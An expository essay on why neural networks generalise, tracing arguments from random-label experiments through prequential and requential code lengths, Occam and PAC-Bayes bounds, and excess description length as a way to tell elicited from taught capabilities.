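# Compression and sequential learning as accounts of what neural networks learn

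## The problem of generalisation and the argument in outline

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called parameters. Training sets the parameters using examples, such as photographs paired with the names of what they show, or text paired with the word that comes next. The network generalises when it also predicts accurately on new examples from the same source. It can instead memorise a training example, fitting it in a way that helps with no other example, as a student might learn an answer key by heart. Large networks have ample capacity to memorise, yet on real data they mostly generalise. Explaining why is one of the central open questions in the theory of machine learning.

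Two ideas recur in attempts to explain why neural networks generalise. One is that training compresses the data. The network learns a description of the examples that is much shorter than a list of them, and short descriptions tend to hold for new cases. The other is that training changes a network in small steps, so it learns regularities one after another, starting with those on which many related examples agree. These are separate claims, and either could be false while the other is true, though writers often conflate them.

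### A network that can memorise anything

The question took its present form from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They then replaced every training label with a random one and retrained the same networks with the same settings. With the true labels, a version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. With the random labels, it again matched every training label, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing would give.

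Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones, although random labels have no relation to the images. On ImageNet, with about a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without being tuned for them. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learn whatever signal remains and memorise the random labels.

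This is a problem for the standard explanation of generalisation, which relies on capacity, or how flexibly a family of functions can fit arbitrary labels. Classical learning theory proves that if a family's capacity is low relative to the number of training examples, then training error is probably close to error on new data for every function in the family. A family that can fit random labels has capacity near the maximum, so the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful.

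Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why we cannot solve the problem by saying that training only ever reaches a small, simple subset of the functions a network could compute. If that subset were simple, training on random labels would have left a high training error, but it left almost none. Regularisation, the various devices practitioners use to push a network towards simpler functions, does not solve the problem either. The Inception network's test accuracy on true labels was 89.05% with random cropping of the images and a penalty on large parameters, compared with the 85.75% given above without either.

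These results are consistent with the classical theorem, which gives sufficient conditions for good generalisation; a network may still generalise without meeting them. But capacity alone cannot explain generalisation, because the architecture, its size and the training procedure were the same in both runs and only the labels differed. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, divide the remaining problem into two questions. What property of a dataset determines how well a network trained on it will generalise? And since many parameter settings fit the real data perfectly, including some that merely memorise it, how does training arrive at one that generalises?

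### What happens in one step of training

Training needs a number, called the loss, that measures how badly the network is doing. A classifier outputs a probability for each possible label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and large when the network confidently predicts a wrong label.

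Imagine nudging one parameter by a tiny amount and noting how much the loss changes, then doing the same for every other parameter. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. (Software computes the whole list at once, without any nudging.) The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small enough move the opposite way lowers it. Each example has a gradient of its own, the per-example gradient. In practice a program takes a batch of examples, averages their gradients and changes all the parameters once. That change is an update, and a number called the learning rate scales it:

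new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) trained a network of roughly 1.6 million parameters on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1. Training ran for 100,000 updates, or about 170 passes through the data.

### The loss as a code length

The logarithm in the loss also has a meaning in communication theory. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the images and an identical copy of the network. Both can compute the network's probabilities, so they can agree on short codewords for probable labels and long ones for improbable labels. Each binary digit splits the supply of codewords in half, so a three-digit codeword uses up 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 of it. A label to which the network gives probability 1/8 takes 3 bits to send,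 since −log₂(1/8) = 3. If training raises the probability to 1/2, it takes only 1 bit. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes needs about 3.3 bits for every label.

Most probabilities are not powers of one half, but arithmetic coding, which encodes a whole sequence together, still comes within about two bits of the ideal total length, however long the sequence is. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) notes that the loss developers minimise when training a language model is the length to which the model would compress the text. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point for labels in general, that an improvement in prediction is a reduction in code length.

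So far this is only a change of units, and it does not explain generalisation. A network that has memorised random labels gives each of them a probability near 1, so they take almost no bits to send to a receiver that already has the trained network. A receiver without it needs the network too. The description length therefore counts the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. By that measure, memorising random labels saves nothing, because the information has moved from the labels into the parameters. It is not obvious how to count the bits needed to describe a network with millions of parameters. One way to avoid this problem is the prequential code, which encodes each label with a model trained only on the labels already sent and so never transmits the parameters.

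### Four premises

The argument below connects small updates with compression and generalisation. It is a reconstruction from the work of several authors, not all of whom would accept every step.

1. One update changes the network only a little, in a direction that the current gradient sets.
2. The network therefore acquires a regularity only if acquiring part of it already lowers the loss, and it acquires regularities in sequence.
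3. Updates on related examples add up, while those peculiar to one example do not.
4. What adds up across examples shortens the description of the data, and a short description predicts new data well.

The claim about single updates is almost purely mathematical. Chatterjee derives that, for a small enough step along the full gradient, the loss falls by approximately the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. The gradient describes only the slope at the current parameters, so it carries no information about a much better setting some distance away. The remaining empirical question is whether the learning rates used in practice are small enough for the approximation to hold.

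The argument depends much more on the step from there to sequential learning, which is mostly empirical. A network learning to recognise handwritten digits can tell a 0 or an 8 from a 1 once it detects closed loops, so its loss falls before it can tell a 6 from a 9. With a combination lock, by contrast, getting three of the four digits right opens nothing. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, an online essay, compares a solution that needs 20 parameters right at once with one made of two parts, each of which needs 10 and lowers the loss by itself. If every parameter had only two possible values, blind search would face about a million combinations in the first case and about two thousand in the second. Training follows the gradient rather than searching blindly, but the comparison is apt when no part of a regularity lowers the loss, because the gradient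 then gives no guidance towards it.

How much networks learn piece by piece in this way depends on the data and the architecture, and can't be inferred just from the fact that updates are small. Learning "in sequence" is a further claim, because two regularities might both lower the loss from the start and develop side by side. For one to come before the other, it must either be faster to learn or supply something the other needs.

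In one sense, updates on related examples add up by simple arithmetic, because each update is an average over the examples. Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate this with a model that multiplies six input numbers by six weights and sums the results. There are four training examples and a fifth held back as a test. Each example has one input feature that is active for it alone, and all five share a sixth feature that agrees with the correct answer. The weights start at zero, and each training example pushes its own weight and the shared weight equally hard, so in the average over the four, the shared weight moves four times as far as each of the four individual weights. Training ends with the shared weight at 0.8 and the four individual weights at 0.2. The prediction on the test example, whose own feature never occurred in training, is then four fifths of the correct value. In a second dataset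 without the shared feature, training drives each of the four individual weights to 1, and the prediction on the test example is 0. Those weights would also have fitted the original dataset perfectly, but gradient descent did not arrive at them there, even without any explicit instruction to prefer the shared feature.

The individual weights still moved, so "do not add up" means that learning is slower, not absent. Given enough passes, a network memorises what it cannot otherwise fit, as the random-label runs showed. The blog essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* attributes the faster learning of shared structure to its more frequent and more consistent updates. With Chatterjee's batches of 100, a quirk of a single digit image contributes to one update in 600, while the shape common to all the sevens contributes to nearly every update. Only measurement can show whether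 the per-example gradients of real data have large components in common, a property known as gradient coherence.

The last premise joins a claim about updates to a claim about description length. Shared structure plausibly shortens the description, because a rule that covers thousands of labels has to be stated only once and saves bits on each of them, whereas a note about one label takes about as many bits as it saves. But updates do not measure length, and a pattern common to many examples could still take many bits to state. The link between what adds up across examples and what is short therefore needs separate evidence.

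A counting theorem supports the claim that a short description predicts well. If we fix a language for describing rules before looking at the data, at most 2ᵏ rules can have a description of k bits or fewer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) takes this scarcity as the key consequence of measuring rules in bits. A rule that errs on a fraction ε of new cases will fit n independent examples by luck with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that any rule of k bits or fewer with an error rate of at least ε fits them all is therefore at most 2ᵏ × (1 − ε)ⁿ. With k = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1%, that is less than one in ten trillion, so a 100-bit rule that fits all 10,000 examples almost certainly errs on less than 1% of new cases. If k is itself 10,000, enough to write out a yes-or-no label for every example, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

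This calculation does not depend on the rules being short. The same guarantee holds for any list of 2¹⁰⁰ rules, however contorted, as long as the list is fixed in advance. Sterkenburg and colleagues object on these lines to explanations that appeal to the simplicity of individual models. Description length depends on the language, and a rule that is short in one encoding can be long in another. Guarantees of this type are informative only when some rule that fits the data is short in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the data. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes this assumption look like a familiar principle of method. The theorem still holds, but it cannot by itself explain why networks succeed on photographs or text. That also requires showing that these data have short descriptions in a language suited to neural networks, and that training finds one.

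The compression claim can hold without the sequential claim. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, attribute the preference for simple functions to the architecture, which makes some functions more probable than others before any training. An account of this kind does not need to explain the order in which a network learns. Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry debate a related proposal in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* (Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that gives shorter programs exponentially more weight.) Lucius suggests that simple functions correspond to exponentially more parameter settings than complicated ones, so a setting picked at random from those that fit the data would probably compute something simple. Dmitry replies that networks do not pick at random, and that there must also be a path of learnable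 steps from a typical starting point to the solution. The solution with the most parameter settings may have no such path. Lucius agrees that this matters a great deal and calls his own account a simplified first approximation.

One can also accept sequential learning but doubt that it leads to compression. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* argues that because training proceeds step by step, it should end with a collection of easy partial solutions even where a shorter, more unified one exists. The two accounts differ most in what they predict for a function that has a very short description but whose parts don't lower the loss until all of them are in place. Networks should learn such a function readily if they simply favour the solution that takes up the most room among the parameter settings that fit the data, but they should fail if they can learn only by steps that each lower the loss.

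## Measuring what a network has learned by code length

To test whether training finds short descriptions, we need a way to count the bits in a trained network. The obvious count is so high that it makes every large network look like a very poor compressor. Other codes can reduce the total by a factor of thousands with about the same accuracy.

### The two-part code

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) treats the question as a transmission problem. The set-up is the same as before, except that the receiver has only the images and no trained network.

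Without a network, the sender can use a uniform code, which treats all ten classes as equally likely and uses log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits per label. The labels of the 60,000 MNIST digits take 199 kilobits (thousand bits), and those of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take 166 kilobits. A network has compressed the labels only if the total code length with the network is lower.

A two-part code follows the definition of description length directly. The sender transmits the network's parameters first, then the labels, encoded with the network's probabilities. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest total length. A more detailed model takes more bits to state, so it has to save at least those extra bits on the labels to be chosen.

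Large networks do very badly on this test if we store their parameters in the usual way. Software usually stores a parameter in 32 bits, so a network with a million parameters takes 32 million bits, about 200 times the 166 kilobits that the uniform code needs for the CIFAR-10 labels. Even perfect predictions would save only those 166 kilobits. Engineers shrink networks to fit on phones by deleting some parameters and storing the rest with fewer digits, but the best such result that Blier and Ollivier found for CIFAR-10 still took more than 14 million bits.

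The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much a network has learned. Before training, the parameters are random numbers from a generator, and a receiver with the same generator can reproduce all of them from one short seed. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network with billions of parameters that has trained on only a few examples must be highly compressible, because so little information has gone into it. Methods that work on the final parameters cannot exploit this, because training has changed nearly all of the parameters slightly, and they can be rounded only so coarsely before the predictions change.

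One experiment that Blier and Ollivier cite suggests how large the overcount is. It restricted training to a random 290-dimensional slice of a network's parameter space, and the network still reached 90% accuracy on MNIST. The receiver can regenerate the slice from a seed, so sending the network takes 290 32-bit numbers, or 9,280 bits, plus the bits needed to correct its errors on the labels.

### The prequential code

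In the prequential code, sender and receiver agree beforehand on the architecture, the initial parameters, the training program and a seed for any random choices the program makes. They also divide the labels into blocks. Then they proceed as follows:

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels with the uniform code.
2. Both parties train the network on that block. Since they run the same program on the same data, they end up with identical networks.
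3. The sender encodes the second block with this network's probabilities. The receiver has the same probabilities and can decode it.
4. Both train again, now on the first two blocks, and use the result for the third block. They continue until the receiver has every label.

At the end, the receiver can train on the complete set and obtain the same final network as the sender, although no parameter ever crossed the channel. With blocks of a single label, and with pᵢ for the network's probabilities after training on the first i labels, the total is

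L = −log₂ p₀(y₁) − log₂ p₁(y₂) − … − log₂ pₙ₋₁(yₙ)

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) describes this sum as the area under a learning curve. The curve shows the number of bits needed to encode each new label, plotted against the number of labels already sent. With ten classes, it starts at about 3.3 bits and falls as the network improves. If the network learns from few examples, the curve drops early and the area under it is small.

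Blier and Ollivier measured the area for several architectures on both datasets and reported the best result. They also tried a variational code, a form of two-part code that transmits each parameter only as precisely as the predictions require. The two-part figures below leave out the bits needed to encode the labels, so the true totals are higher.

| Code | MNIST labels (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 labels (kilobits) |
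|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no network | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per parameter | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, after shrinking the network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The prequential code is 2.1% of the uniform code's length on MNIST (4.10 of 199 kbits) and 27% on CIFAR-10 (45.3 of 166 kbits). Averaged over 60,000 MNIST labels and 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, that is 0.07 bits per digit and 0.91 bits per photograph, compared with 3.32 bits per label for the uniform code. These averages include the early labels, which the network predicted after almost no training. The networks also had the best test accuracy in the comparison, with 99.5% on MNIST and 93.3% on CIFAR-10, where one of the shrunken networks matched them.

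Early labels can take more bits than the uniform code's 3.32, because a large network trained on a few hundred images may be confidently wrong about the next ones. On CIFAR-10, the best network needed about 1,000 images before it used fewer bits per label than the uniform code, and about 5,000 before its total code length was shorter. The sender can avoid much of this excess by starting with a simpler model and switching later.

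Blier and Ollivier prove by counting programs that almost no sequence of random labels has a description much shorter than the uniform code. For 50,000 random labels in ten classes, the chance that some program saves more than 21 of the uniform code's 166,096 bits is below one in a million.

The total so far leaves out the training program that the two parties agreed on. Elmoznino and colleagues note that a complete description must include it, since otherwise one could cheat by writing the answers into the program. A standard training script adds a fixed number of bits regardless of dataset size. The omission matters more when the program starts from a pretrained network, because the network's parameters may already contain much of what it would otherwise have learned from the labels.

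### Why unpredictable data inflate the prequential code

The prequential code describes the data exactly, including the parts that nobody could predict. These parts add little to the code length when the data are labels for photographs of cats and trucks, because the image nearly determines the label. But in ordinary text, many words could plausibly come next, so even a perfect model of English would need several bits to encode the next word.

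Qiu and colleagues make this precise by splitting the expected code length in two:

expected prequential length = entropy of the data + total shortfall of the model

Entropy is the expected code length when the true probabilities are known, and it grows with every new training example. The shortfall is the average number of extra bits needed when we encode the data with the network's probabilities instead of the true ones, which is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A billion fair coin flips have an entropy of a billion bits, so their prequential code would average at least that length, although a network can learn nothing from them except that the coin is fair.

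A common remedy is to subtract the code length of the training data under the final network from the prequential length, on the reasoning that the remainder is the information in the parameters. Excess description length subtracts the code length of new data instead. The difference is easy to compute, but no receiver could rebuild the network from a message of that length, so it is an estimate of the network's description length, not the length of an actual code.

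### Requential coding

Qiu and colleagues replace the exact training data with other data that would have served equally well. To reproduce what a network has learned from English text, the receiver can use different sentences with the same statistics, provided they take few bits to transmit.

Their method uses two networks. The sender and the receiver each hold a copy of the student, which is the network they want to encode. Only the sender has the teacher, which usually has the same architecture and trains on real data, staying somewhat ahead of the student. Both parties also have the same random number generator, so they can produce identical numbered lists of candidate batches written by the student. Each training step then runs as follows:

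1. The sender goes through the student's candidates and uses the teacher's probabilities to pick one, by a rule which ensures that the chosen batch has the same distribution as a batch written by the teacher.
2. The sender transmits the number of that candidate.
3. The receiver regenerates the batch from its number, and both parties train their copies of the student on it.

The number of bits needed for a step depends on how much the two networks' predictions differ. Suppose the teacher gives a certain batch eight times the probability that the student does. The sender must search roughly eight candidates to find such a batch, and sending a number of that size takes about log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The logarithm of this probability ratio, averaged over all the batches the teacher might write, is exactly the KL divergence between teacher and student. If their predictions match completely, the first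 candidate works and the message is only a few bits long. Likewise, once both networks predict heads half the time, further coin flips add very little to the code length. Encoding the candidate's number adds a small overhead, and the expected length of a message is at most KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits per batch.

The method also avoids some of the prequential shortfall. In the prequential code, each example adds the full distance between the network and the truth to the code length, even though one update closes only a small part of that distance. In the requential code, each step adds only the distance to a teacher slightly ahead of the network. The first premise of the argument, that one update changes a network only a little, therefore bears directly on code length. If a network can learn by a series of small corrections, a sender can describe the whole series in few bits.

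Nobody has transmitted a large network in this way. The search tries around 2^KL candidates per step, which is infeasible for large batches. Qiu and colleagues instead measure the code length by drawing the batches directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. They prove that a code of approximately this length exists, and the theorems on generalisation require only that it exists.

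The comparison used networks of 100 million parameters, trained on two billion tokens (units of data, here characters, word fragments or pixels). The data were web text from OpenWebText and FineWeb, and small images from CIFAR-5M. The requential code was ten to a hundred times shorter per token than the prequential code. The prequential code was longer than the 3.2 billion bits needed to store the parameters at 32 bits each, so it was useless as a description of the network. The requential code took less than 4 bits per parameter, which is about as far as engineers can round the parameters of language models without much loss of accuracy. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation, it took about 1 bit per parameter, or a twentieth of a bit per training token.

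The requential code also separates structure from noise. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on five billion tokens each of random strings, endlessly repeating strings, images and text. The networks learned little from either kind of string, a substantial amount from images and most from text, as measured by requential code length. The prequential code gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text, because entropy dominated all three. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had earlier introduced the name epiplexity, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, for the structural information in a dataset that a learner with limited computing power can extract. They found that it is typically orders of magnitude smaller than the random information.

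### Larger networks with shorter descriptions

Qiu and colleagues found that a larger network can have a shorter description than a smaller one that performs equally well. They trained networks of increasing size on the same data and recorded the requential code length at which each reached the smallest network's final loss. The code length shrank as the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold, up to 247 million on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M and a billion on FineWeb. They found the same pattern in ensembles, which are groups of networks that average their predictions. An ensemble of eight networks had eight times the parameters of one but reached the same loss with a shorter code.

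Larger networks can reach a given loss with a shorter code because they learn more from each example and so need fewer corrections, which are all the sender transmits. Part of the gain, though, comes from the extra computation that the receiver of a large network does when decoding. Qiu and colleagues think it plausible that small networks would compress further if a larger network encoded their training data. The result therefore does not establish that large networks compute simpler functions in an absolute sense, but it does show that a network with a billion parameters need not take billions of bits to describe.

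### Why a short description limits the generalisation gap

The counting argument in the previous section covered rules that fit every training example. Real networks make some training errors, so the useful quantity is the generalisation gap, the difference between error on new data and error on the training data. An Occam bound uses the length of the model's description to limit this gap, and can be derived in four steps.

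The argument starts with a single model chosen before anyone sees the data. Its training error is an average over n independent examples, so it is rarely far from the true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). With 50,000 examples and t = 1%, this bound is about 1 in 22,000.

However, training picks a model after seeing the data, and among very many models some will look good by luck, so we need a guarantee that covers all of them at once. If we accept a total failure probability of δ, say 5%, we can allot δ × 2^(−L) to each model with a description of L bits.

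The shares add up to at most δ because, as with the codewords for labels, an L-bit codeword uses up a fraction 2^(−L) of the supply, and the fractions total at most 1. This requires a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver knows where each one ends.

Finally, set the chance of failure for each model equal to its share and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the code satisfies

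error on new data ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Because this holds for every model simultaneously, it holds for whichever one training selects. With n = 50,000 and δ = 5%, a description of 1,000 bits limits the gap to about 8 percentage points, and one of 10,000 bits limits it to about 26. With 32 million bits, the formula gives 1,490 percentage points, which is no limit because the gap can't exceed 100. The limit depends mainly on the number of bits per training example.

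PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this from single models to distributions over models. Suppose one in every thousand random parameter settings would predict about equally well. The sender can then send one of these settings, no matter which, in about 10 bits, even if specifying a particular one exactly would take millions. In the formula, L becomes the KL divergence between the distribution that training produces and a prior distribution fixed in advance. The guarantee covers the average error of models drawn from the trained distribution.

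For years such bounds were too loose to apply to large language models. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, observed that earlier ones were vacuous at a billion parameters, and that where they did hold, they covered models compressed so severely that they wrote poor text. There is also the difficulty that the words in a document are not independent examples. Qiu and colleagues use a version of the theorem that compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text, so that it needs no independence between tokens. In that version the gap depends mainly on C, roughly the description length per training token:

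gap ≤ C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C

Here V is the number of different tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies.

The requential code in this formula gave informative bounds for language models of up to a billion parameters. These bounds were tighter than those calculated on the unrealistic assumption that every parameter could be rounded to 4 bits without losing accuracy. On two billion characters of OpenWebText, the guaranteed loss on new text fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the networks grew from 1.7 to 247 million parameters. (A nat is about 1.44 bits, and guessing uniformly among the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.56 nats.) When the training data grew in proportion to the network, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power law. If that trend continues, the guaranteed gap, which was 0.26 nats for the largest OpenWebText network, will shrink towards zero.

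These guarantees apply to the student, which trained on text selected from its own output, but not to the teacher, which is the same network trained in the ordinary way. The student's loss on real data stayed close to the teacher's, so it is a reasonable stand-in. The code length also cannot decrease during training, even when the network forgets what it learned earlier. When Qiu and colleagues trained a network repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, which they interpreted as a prediction of overfitting. Some of that worsening may reflect information that the network no longer holds.

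The bounds support the last premise of the argument as far as it concerns prediction. A network whose description is short relative to its training data will do about as well on new data as on old. The objection by Sterkenburg and colleagues still applies, since the theorem needs only a list of models fixed in advance. In the requential case, the list consists of the students that a sender can reach from a given starting point with a short message. Measurements show that networks trained on web text are on this list, but the theorem does not explain why text has models that can be reached with such short messages.

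### When a short prequential code implies generalisation

The prequential code would be convenient to use in the same way, since it is far simpler to compute and applies directly to the network of interest. To justify this use, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) set out to show in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the regret bounds the length of a real description of the parameters. The regret, which is the common remedy described above, is the prequential code length minus the code length of the same training labels under the final network.

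Their description relies on knowing the training procedure. If the images stayed fixed and the labels varied as they naturally might, training would end at some parameter settings more often than at others, and a sender could give the common ones short codewords. Yang and colleagues prove that if training is deterministic, meaning that the same data always lead to the same parameters, the average regret is at least the average length of this description. If training is partly random, the regret bounds the information that the parameters carry about the labels.

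The proof needs a condition. The final network must give the training labels a probability at least as high as someone could who knew only the images, the final parameters and how training works. This is easy to satisfy when the network fits its labels well and many different sets of labels would have led to the same parameters, because the parameters then leave the labels uncertain. Yang and colleagues name two situations in which the condition fails:

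- The network underfits, so it gives even its own training labels a low probability.
- The network memorises so strongly that its parameters all but identify the training labels.

Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network, since that would require knowing where training ends for every possible set of labels.

Regret is more misleading when a network underfits than when it memorises. If a network fits random labels perfectly, their code length under the final network is almost zero, while the prequential code cannot be much shorter than the uniform one. The regret is then about 3.3 bits per label for ten classes, which is appropriately high for a network that has learned nothing useful. But a network that never learns anything has a regret near zero and no generalisation gap, because it does equally badly on old and new data. Low regret is therefore a sign of accurate prediction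 only when the training loss is also low.

Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error from the regret, but the bound is vacuous because, however small the regret, it never excludes the possibility that every test prediction is wrong. An Occam bound requires a code that is fixed before the training examples are chosen, and their code for the parameters depends on the training images. They therefore pool the training and test examples and have the sender also state which ones were for training. That statement adds too many bits to the code. For example, there are six ways to divide four examples into two for training and two for testing. If a network is right on both training examples and wrong on both test examples, a random division would have put both errors on the test side with probability 1/6. The bound excludes only outcomes whose probability is below a threshold, and the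 bits needed to name the division already lower that threshold to less than 1/6. The same holds for any number of examples, even if the network makes some training errors. A second bound, for training with random elements, has the same defect.

Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying depth, batch size and the penalty on large parameters. Among those with training accuracy above 85%, the correlation between regret and generalisation gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in error rate. The best competing measure, which combines estimates of the information in the parameters and in the network's internal representations, reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for error. Results were similar for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, apart from three that underfitted badly and had negative regret.

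Much of this correlation follows from how the two quantities are defined. When the sender encodes a new block, the network has not yet seen its labels, so each block works as a small test set. The regret per label is therefore the average loss on unseen images over the course of training, minus the final training loss. The generalisation gap differs only in using the final loss on unseen images instead of the average. About half of the labels are encoded after the network has seen roughly half of the data or more, when its performance is probably close to its final level, so we would expect the two quantities to move together. The regret is still useful in practice because it needs no separate test set.

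If the examples arrive in random order from one source, the expected prequential code length of each label equals the network's loss on new data at that stage. The average code length per label therefore estimates the average loss on new data across all stages. If the code is short, the final network generalises well, as long as it is no worse than its predecessors and the training program did not already contain the answers. But this comes close to saying that a network which predicted new examples well all along will go on doing so. Blier and Ollivier acknowledge this when they attribute the efficiency of the code to how well the network generalises at each stage. A short prequential code is good evidence that a network generalises, but it cannot explain why, because the code is short only if the network was already predicting well after seeing a small part of the data.

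## How much information training absorbs per example and per update

A network may absorb most of what it learns from its first hundred examples, or a little from each of a million. The total code length does not distinguish these cases, but the prequential code can, because it records how many bits were needed to encode each label before the network had trained on it.

### Surplus and excess description length

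Suppose a network trains on four examples in turn, and their labels take 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 bits to encode, so the prequential code length is 2.6 bits. Afterwards the network needs 0.3 bits on average for a new label from the same source, so four new labels would take 1.2 bits. The difference, 1.4 bits, is the excess description length (EDL). In general, with ℓᵢ for the code length of the i-th label under the network trained on the labels before it,

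EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × final loss on new data

Donoway and colleagues interpret the 1.4 bits as information about the task that has moved from the labels into the parameters. The four examples contribute 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 bits.

EDL is a variant of surplus description length (SDL), which Whitney and colleagues proposed in 2021. SDL subtracts the lowest loss that any setting of the parameters could reach:

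SDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × lowest possible loss on new data

If the best possible network needed 0.2 bits per label, SDL in the example would be 2.6 − 0.8 = 1.8 bits. This is 0.4 bits more than EDL because the trained network still needs 0.1 bits more than the best one for each of the four labels. Computing SDL requires the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows for photographs or text, whereas EDL can be computed from just a training log and a test set.

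A measure of absorbed information should not be negative, and Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero on average if no update raises the expected loss on new data. Each ℓᵢ equals, on average, the network's loss on new data at that stage, so if that loss never rises, no ℓᵢ is on average below the final loss. Overfitting breaks this condition. If further passes over the same four examples raised the final loss on new data to 0.9 bits, EDL would be 2.6 − 3.6 = −1.0 bits, even though the network would have stored a good deal of information about those examples.

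EDL also depends on how fast the network learns. Suppose a lower learning rate had given code lengths of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 bits, and later passes had still brought the final loss down to 0.3. EDL would then be 3.4 − 1.2 = 2.2 bits, even though the final network would predict no better. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a merit, since training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information from data. But it means that EDL measures how many bits the learning took, which is not quite the same as how many the final network holds.

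### What the measure counts

Donoway and colleagues work out EDL for several idealised learners. When labels are assigned at random from ten classes, encoding a label takes about 3.3 bits before training and encoding a new one takes the same afterwards, so EDL is about zero. Their proof assumes the learner keeps giving every class equal probability. A network that memorises the labels, as in the random-label experiment, becomes confidently wrong about new ones, so its final loss on them rises above 3.3 bits and EDL falls below zero. Regret stays high in this case, because it also includes what the network has memorised.

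One example can sometimes remove much of a learner's uncertainty. Suppose eight rules are equally probable, and for a given input, one predicts "yes" and seven predict "no". A "yes" label leaves only one possible rule, which removes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. The learner had given "yes" a probability of 1/8, so the label also took 3 bits to encode. A "no" label rules out only one of the eight rules and removes 0.19 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each label, is 0.54 bits.

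Donoway and colleagues claim that the information a label gives about the rule can exceed the label's own entropy. A basic inequality of information theory rules this out on average, so a yes-or-no label gives an average of at most 1 bit. Their formal proposition is consistent with the inequality only because its two conditions together imply that the number of rules equals the number of possible labels.

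Their broader point still holds after the correction, because a few bits can produce a large improvement if they apply to every later case. The question "What is 2 + 2?" might call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model can already give all three kinds of answer and assigns them equal probability, one example provides the log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits needed to determine which kind to give to every such question.

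A rule that applies to few cases contributes little to EDL, however well the network learns it. If the rule saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs, the average loss falls by only 0.01 bits. EDL can therefore be small even when a network has learned an ability that matters a great deal in the rare cases that need it.

When a task has many separate parts, the information absorbed per example can rise before it falls. Donoway and colleagues model a task with K concepts, each learned from one example. Early on, most new examples concern unfamiliar concepts, so the loss on them is high, but the final loss is also high and the difference is small. With 100 concepts worth 1 bit each, EDL per example is about 0.05 bits after 10 examples, peaks at 0.30 after about 179, and falls to 0.10 after 1,000.

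The format of the answers can distort this curve. If every answer must begin with "The answer is", a model learns the phrase from a few examples, so EDL per example starts high and then drops, even if the model has learned nothing about the answers themselves. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the bits of the answer itself.

### Eliciting and teaching

These models were groundwork for the practical question of whether fine-tuning, the further training of a model already trained on a large body of data, elicits a capability or teaches it. Fine-tuning elicits a capability if the model already had it and needed only a prompt or a nudge to use it, and teaches it if the model lacked it. Before fine-tuning, a model that never uses a skill gets the same test scores as one without it. The difference matters to anyone assessing whether a model could be dangerous, because a latent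 skill may take very little data to bring out.

Donoway and colleagues propose that bits can distinguish elicitation from teaching. In elicitation, EDL per example should fall from the start and the total should be small, whereas in teaching it should rise at first, as in the model with 100 concepts, and the total should be large. They preview results from a companion paper that found this pattern on arithmetic and reasoning tasks in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. First teaching a model multiplication in one notation changed a related task from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern and reduced the information it required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Randomly permuting the labels brought EDL close to zero.

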